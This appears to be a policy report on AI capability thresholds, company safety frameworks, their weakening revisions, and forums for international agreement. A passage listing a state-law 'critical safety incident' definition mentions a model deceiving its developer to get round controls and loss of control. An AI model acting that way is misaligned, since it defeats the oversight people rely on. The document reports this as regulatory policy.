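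Many analysts read China's position as deliberately ambiguous, which let it support a ban while its armed forces continued their own work. The United States and Russia also avoided a firm definition. The United States argued in 2017 that the group did not need a working one, and Russia maintained for years that existing law was enough. All three were investing in military autonomy. A state that does not yet know which weapons it will want has little reason to accept a definition that might later cover them.

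The competing texts of 2023 showed the same division. The United States, Britain, Japan and four other countries proposed draft articles based on existing humanitarian law. Pakistan called for a new binding instrument, and other states, including several in Latin America, submitted a full draft protocol. The members then asked the group to formulate elements of an instrument without deciding whether it would be binding, and to report to a review conference in November 2026.

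The chair's "rolling text" brought the definitions closer together. It offered a working description of the weapons instead of a final definition, so delegations could discuss rules without first giving up their positions. By September 2025, 42 states were ready to begin negotiations based on that text. Support was much wider in the General Assembly, where, unlike in the group, no single country can block a decision. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold further consultations, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. A year later the United States also voted against a similar resolution.

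The weapons talks were about what armies could own and use, so they are not an exact comparison for AI models. A capability threshold that leads only to a notification would require much less of a government. But the Chinese definition of 2018 shows that counting signatures can mislead, because a country can accept a definition without giving anything up if it is narrow enough to exclude everything the country has or wants. An AI agreement could have the same flaw if it called a model dangerous only when it caused mass deaths entirely by itself and could not be shut down. Before signing, negotiators could test a proposed definition by checking whether any existing model meets it.

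## Do shared definitions change anything without binding rules?

Shared definitions have changed what AI companies publish, but they have done much less to settle the level at which a model becomes too dangerous. Twelve of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments have published a safety framework. Few of those frameworks contain thresholds that an outsider could measure, and several companies later loosened theirs. California and the European Union now give such frameworks a role in law, although developers still set their own thresholds.

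### Why a promise that binds nobody might matter

Lawyers use the term soft law for political commitments, such as the Paris Call, that are not legally binding but that other parties expect signatories to keep. Political scientists grade an agreement by how firmly it binds the parties, how precise its wording is, and how much power it gives a third party such as a court. These qualities can vary separately. The missile regime's 300-kilometre limit is precise but has no legal force of its own, while a treaty against "dangerous AI" could bind every signatory without specifying what laboratories should test.

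Soft law also saves time, is easier to revise as governments learn, and limits the damage from mistakes. In the earlier example of a model just above a threshold, a laboratory that made only ten runs got the wrong answer 17 per cent of the time. A government that expects such errors has good reason to avoid an agreement that penalises it for every bad result.

A shared term can also help governments that cannot compel one another to act. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. They picked what they expected the other person to pick, which Schelling called a focal point. An official who needs a number for a new rule is in a similar position, because a number that other governments already use is the easiest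 to defend.

The compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations seems to have spread in this way. California and New York used it in their laws in 2025, after President Trump rescinded the executive order that introduced it.

Public promises also let outsiders point to a breach. In 1975, 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act, which included promises on human rights but was not a treaty. Within 18 months, dissidents in Moscow and Prague had formed groups that documented violations and cited their own governments' signatures. No court could hear their complaints, and many of them went to prison, but Western governments raised their cases at follow-up meetings for years. This works only if the promise is clear enough for an outsider to show that it was broken.

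### From Seoul to Brussels and Sacramento

In May 2024, the companies at the Seoul summit promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. In July 2025, the EU's code of practice asked its signatories to define "measurable" risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) presents this wording alongside California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities "that could pose a catastrophic risk".

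The voluntary Seoul promise to name thresholds has a close counterpart in Californian law, which allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. But California did not enact a general ban to match the firmest part of the promise, which was not to develop or deploy a model whose risk stays above the threshold.

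The evidence that Seoul caused any of this is only moderate. The dates fit, and the laws require the same kind of document. But according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, the Seoul commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. Legislators could have copied those companies directly, and the overlapping wording does not show which text they used.

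Seoul's effect on the number of frameworks is easier to see. METR compared three companies' policies in August 2024 and twelve in December 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that companies had announced over half of the frameworks in 2025, the year of the Seoul deadline. By the time California passed its law, legislators could require every large developer to do what most of the leading ones already did. Some companies would probably have published frameworks without Seoul, because customers asked for them or because they expected regulation. Nobody has estimated how many.

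Definitions have moved more visibly from one law to another. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), an assessment of nine companies by an American nonprofit, gives a single definition of a "critical safety incident" for both California and New York. It covers four events:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
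- loss of control that leads to death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

California gives developers 15 days to report such an incident, while New York gives them 72 hours. The two states share a definition, though no treaty required it, but they attach different duties to it. Agreeing was easier for them than it would be for two rival countries, because they regulate the same companies and New York's governor wanted the laws to match.

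### Who kept the Seoul promise

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged that ten of the sixteen original signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment by the deadline of 10 February 2025. Six received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B−. This test was stricter than publication alone. xAI was among the ten, although it published a draft on the day of the deadline.

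By the end of 2025, twelve of the eventual 20 signatories had published frameworks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight that had not, including all three Chinese signatories. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* names six companies that broke the promise: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. In September 2026, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of these frameworks for *Silent Revision* and again found twelve developers.

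The table shows where nine leading companies stood on 3 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Zhipu AI is now called Z.ai.

| Company | Signed in Seoul | Published a framework | Reported to the G7 process | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Signed |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Signed |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | Declined |
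| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | Signed the safety and security chapter |
| Mistral | Yes | No | No | Signed |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | No (not based in a G7 country) | No public position |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | No (not based in a G7 country) | No public position |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No (not based in a G7 country) | No public position |

Two years after the Seoul summit, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were still implementing the frameworks they had published. Only Anthropic and Meta had substantially implemented theirs, and for Anthropic at least, that finding is based on the company's own survey answer.

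Mistral's row shows how a voluntary promise and a regulatory one can differ. Signatories of the EU code must give the EU's AI Office a framework, so officials there may be able to read a document that the public cannot.

The fourth column refers to the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, which the G7 launched in February 2025. Participating companies fill in a long questionnaire on seven areas, including risk assessment, security and incident management, and the OECD publishes the answers in full. Because every company answers the same questions, their answers are easier to compare than twelve frameworks with different structures. But a company can complete the questionnaire by describing its own thresholds, without adopting anyone else's.

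Three of the table's six G7-based companies had submitted a report. All three had safety frameworks before Seoul, so the process mainly attracted companies that were already disclosing the most.

### How much of it an outsider could measure

METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, but most are expressed in words rather than numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored each company from 0 to 100 per cent on each of 65 criteria. A practice that a framework did not mention scored zero, and a firm commitment scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less on numerical thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

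The median overall score was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best practice of its rivals on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could have scored higher without a scientific breakthrough. The reviewers marked only the text of each framework, so a careful company with a short document could score badly. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, which is a reason for some caution about the ranking.

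Defining harm in numbers doesn't guarantee agreement either. xAI said it wanted to prevent weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism from causing more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's figure for damage is more than 100 times xAI's, and neither company said what probability of such harm it would accept.

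No company scored above 10 per cent on setting numerical targets for its safeguards against misuse. Such a target might be that fewer than 1 per cent of attempts to get round a model's restrictions succeed. Without a target, a company can honestly report that it has added safeguards, but outsiders cannot tell whether they are enough.

### What companies changed afterwards

Google DeepMind's framework once had a threshold for models that could substantially speed up AI research, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. In September 2025 the company changed the threshold to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates", removing the 2x figure and the 2020 to 2024 baseline. Zhu points out that the accompanying announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened".

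xAI's draft of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the draft's limits, and in August it published a final framework without them. The timing does not prove why xAI removed the thresholds, but anyone who had kept the draft could see that a model had crossed them. xAI also weakened other promises in that version. In February it had said it would notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency, and in August it said that it "may" do so.

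Zhu compared twelve pairs of successive framework versions from seven companies, commitment by commitment. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 75 per cent weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The companies also added 173 new commitments, and if these count as changes, that share falls to slightly less than half. But Meta's 2026 revision and Google DeepMind's latest strengthened more existing commitments than they weakened.

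Readers who relied on the companies' own accounts of their revisions would have missed most of this. In the eight revisions that came with an explanation, companies did not say which commitment had changed and in what direction for 64 per cent of the significant changes. The figure falls to 30 per cent if a general mention of the kind of commitment is enough. Under the stricter standard, companies left out 70 per cent of weakenings and 52 per cent of strengthenings. The exact percentages are uncertain because AI models did much of the sorting and no person checked it independently of Zhu. Two other AI models that classified a sample of 50 commitments also found far more weakenings than strengthenings.

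Legal duties did not obviously make revisions easier to follow. California requires a developer to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change, and the EU code calls for a changelog. Companies failed to identify 60 per cent of the changes in the three explained revisions before California's law took effect and 67 per cent in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law failed, but a company can justify a revision in general terms without listing what it changed. Zhu recommends requiring a list of every significant change and its direction, or a marked-up copy, which Anthropic already publishes for most of its revisions.

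By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn promises to stop on their own if a model approached their red lines, according to the Future of Life Institute. This was the most important retreat. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded more broadly that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had put a durable alternative in place.

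### Are the words cheap?

Sceptics argue that companies freely make promises that carry no penalty, then drop them when they become inconvenient. Mistral's record supports this view. It signed in Seoul, had still not published a framework two years later, and then signed the Paris Call alongside heads of government. Its broken promise was easy to see, but their governments still accepted a new one.

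However, companies would have had little reason to rewrite the words if they had been worthless. Anthropic published a long explanation when it dropped its promise to pause, which suggests that it expected people to hold it to the old text. The reviews that exposed these retreats were also possible only because twelve companies had published the same kind of document. This is a limited benefit, because better information about a breach does not repair it.

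An earlier set of promises suggests the same. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on pledges they had made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum all scored at least 66 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged about 41 per cent. The forum's published advice on meeting such commitments may have helped. But its members were also large companies that had signed in the first round, and they may already have been doing much of the work. If so, voluntary promises mainly show which companies are willing to do that work, and a threshold matters most for the companies that are unwilling.

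### Definitions that companies can meet

When companies write their own thresholds, they can choose thresholds they expect to stay below, or ones that depend on what competitors do. Meta's 2025 framework, for example, calls for stopping development only if a model would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios. Suppose two companies train models that can each take over a well-protected corporate network. Neither model uniquely enables the attack, so a threshold worded this way might not apply to either, even though there are now two dangerous models instead of one.

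One answer is a common minimum that companies may exceed but not undercut. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose to set it by estimating how much harm a model would add. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts in a year (N) by the chance of success (P) and the average harm from a success (h), and then subtract the harm that would happen without AI:

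added harm = (N × P × h with AI) − (N × P × h without AI)

Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year at one kind of fraud, 2 per cent succeed, and each success costs $500,000. The yearly harm is $100 million. If a model raises the number of attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 3 per cent, the harm rises to $225 million, so the model adds $125 million. The researchers then multiply the added harm by a factor for how the developer releases the model, with a public service set at 1. If the factor were 0.2 for access limited to vetted users, the added harm would be $25 million, and if it were 2 for open weights, the added harm would be $250 million. Under a common limit of $100 million, the developer could supply the model to vetted users but not to the public.

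The method lets governments compare company thresholds written in different terms, such as OpenAI's, which concern what a model can do, and Google DeepMind's, which concern the harm it adds. Its weakness is the quality of its inputs. Anterola and colleagues describe their own cyber figures as illustrative. They start from an estimate of about $500 billion a year in global cybercrime losses, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 totaled $16.6 billion. They found too little evidence to propose a limit for biological weapons.

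A common floor would remain voluntary until some authority could audit companies and penalise those that fell below it. In the meantime, it would stop two companies from claiming to be equally cautious when one has set its threshold far higher than the other.

### Numbers too early, or words too vague

Some critics worry that early thresholds would lock in poor science. The compute threshold in the two state laws is a good example, since most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 fell below it. Companies, by contrast, revised their frameworks often and tended to remove numbers from their thresholds rather than keep bad ones too long. The risk of locking in a threshold is therefore greatest when legislators copy it into law, and they can reduce that risk by authorizing an official to update the figure.

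Vague agreements can lead to precise ones, which is one answer to the objection that vague wording lets everyone sign because nobody has to change anything. In 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna to protect the ozone layer, but it set no limits on any chemical. Two years later, in Montreal, they agreed to halve the use of the main ozone-destroying gases by the end of the century. Both agreements were binding, so binding force does not explain why only the second set limits. When governments signed the first, they also asked the UN's environment programme to convene talks on the second, and new measurements over Antarctica soon made the matter urgent.

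The Seoul ministers aimed to produce threshold proposals by the next summit, but its new host had other priorities. A vague text is easier to defend if someone is responsible for making it precise.

### Prohibitions first, or standards first

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* argues that governments should start with prohibitions. It calls for an agreement that is operational by the end of 2026, has "robust enforcement mechanisms", and holds all providers of advanced AI to shared thresholds. The agreement would build on existing voluntary commitments and enforce them. With less than a month left, governments have not reached one.

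Agreeing on a ban before settling definitions works best when the ban covers conduct, as in the promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. A ban on models capable of a major cyberattack would first need an agreed test and score. The Biological Weapons Convention shows the risk of a ban without an agreed way to check compliance. The *Global Call* acknowledges this problem by asking for red lines that are "clear and verifiable", but such red lines require the definitions that were supposed to come after the ban.

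Others would leave definitions to technical standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its European counterparts. The EU already plans to do this for part of the work. Its code of practice is meant to fill the gap until European standards are ready, which will be in August 2027 or later, according to the Future of Life Institute.

Voluntary standards can acquire legal weight. World Trade Organization rules generally require members to base technical regulations on relevant international standards, with exceptions that include national security. An international standard for testing AI models could therefore enter many countries' laws without a new treaty. But engineers on a standards committee have no better claim than the testing institutes to decide how much danger a society should accept. Companies employ many of the experts who write standards,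 so they would still have influence over the definitions if a committee took over the work.

### Who could keep the definitions current

Any forum that took on this work would have to repeat it as models improved. The table compares the main candidates.

| Forum | Membership | Expertise | Speed | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Whoever the host invites; 88 countries and organisations endorsed the New Delhi text | Ministers and executives, with outside advice | A meeting every six to twelve months so far | New host and agenda each time |
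| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity | Independent specialists from many countries | A summary report every year | Three-year terms |
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members | Mostly diplomats and officials | Once a year | A standing UN process |
| Standards bodies | National bodies, including American and Chinese ones | Engineers, many from companies | Often about three years for a standard | Permanent, with regular reviews |
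| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Officials, with outside advice | A leaders' summit every year | New president each year |
| Proposed watchdog | Undecided | Could employ its own specialists | Undecided | Permanent, if governments create it |

The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel and the dialogue in August 2025 and limited both to non-military AI. It scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The panel's reports are supposed to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The panel could therefore warn that a test had become too easy for current models, but it could not set the score at which governments should act. The dialogue has the widest membership of any forum in the table, which gives countries without AI developers a voice but makes it harder to agree on an exact threshold.

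Standards bodies have the best procedures for writing a test that two laboratories can repeat, but they are slow. A committee that started work on a cyber test in May 2024, when GPT-4o was new, might publish it in 2027, by which time every leading model could pass. The testing institutes' network works faster, but it has only ten members and leaves the interpretation of results to others.

The watchdog is the only candidate in the table whose supporters want it to be able to slow AI development. In June 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki called for an international organisation that would help the world take coordinated action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* presents this as a joint demand, but the Anthropic statement it quotes, from a week earlier, was about the benefits of being able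 to slow down, and it is less clear that Anthropic wanted the same institution.

Both companies would pause only if several well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. The Future of Life Institute notes that the proposals left open what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide. The trigger would have to be a threshold, so the watchdog would need a shared definition before it could do its main job. Governments could set up the watchdog first and have it write that definition, as the nuclear powers did when they left the IAEA's experts to define a significant quantity.

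The next AI summit, which Switzerland is due to host in Geneva in 2027, could take the matter further. The New Delhi Declaration left no work on thresholds for it to continue, so the subject will return only if the hosts or another government puts it on the agenda.

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 in the same year. After the Paris meeting in November, Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported that Britain wanted to take international AI standards to the G20. The G20 has the advantage of including the United States, China and India, none of which signed the Paris Call. But it works by consensus, so any wording on thresholds would need the consent of an American president who opposes global AI rules. If Britain obtained that consent, the G20 would produce the first summit text on capability thresholds accepted by both the United States and China.
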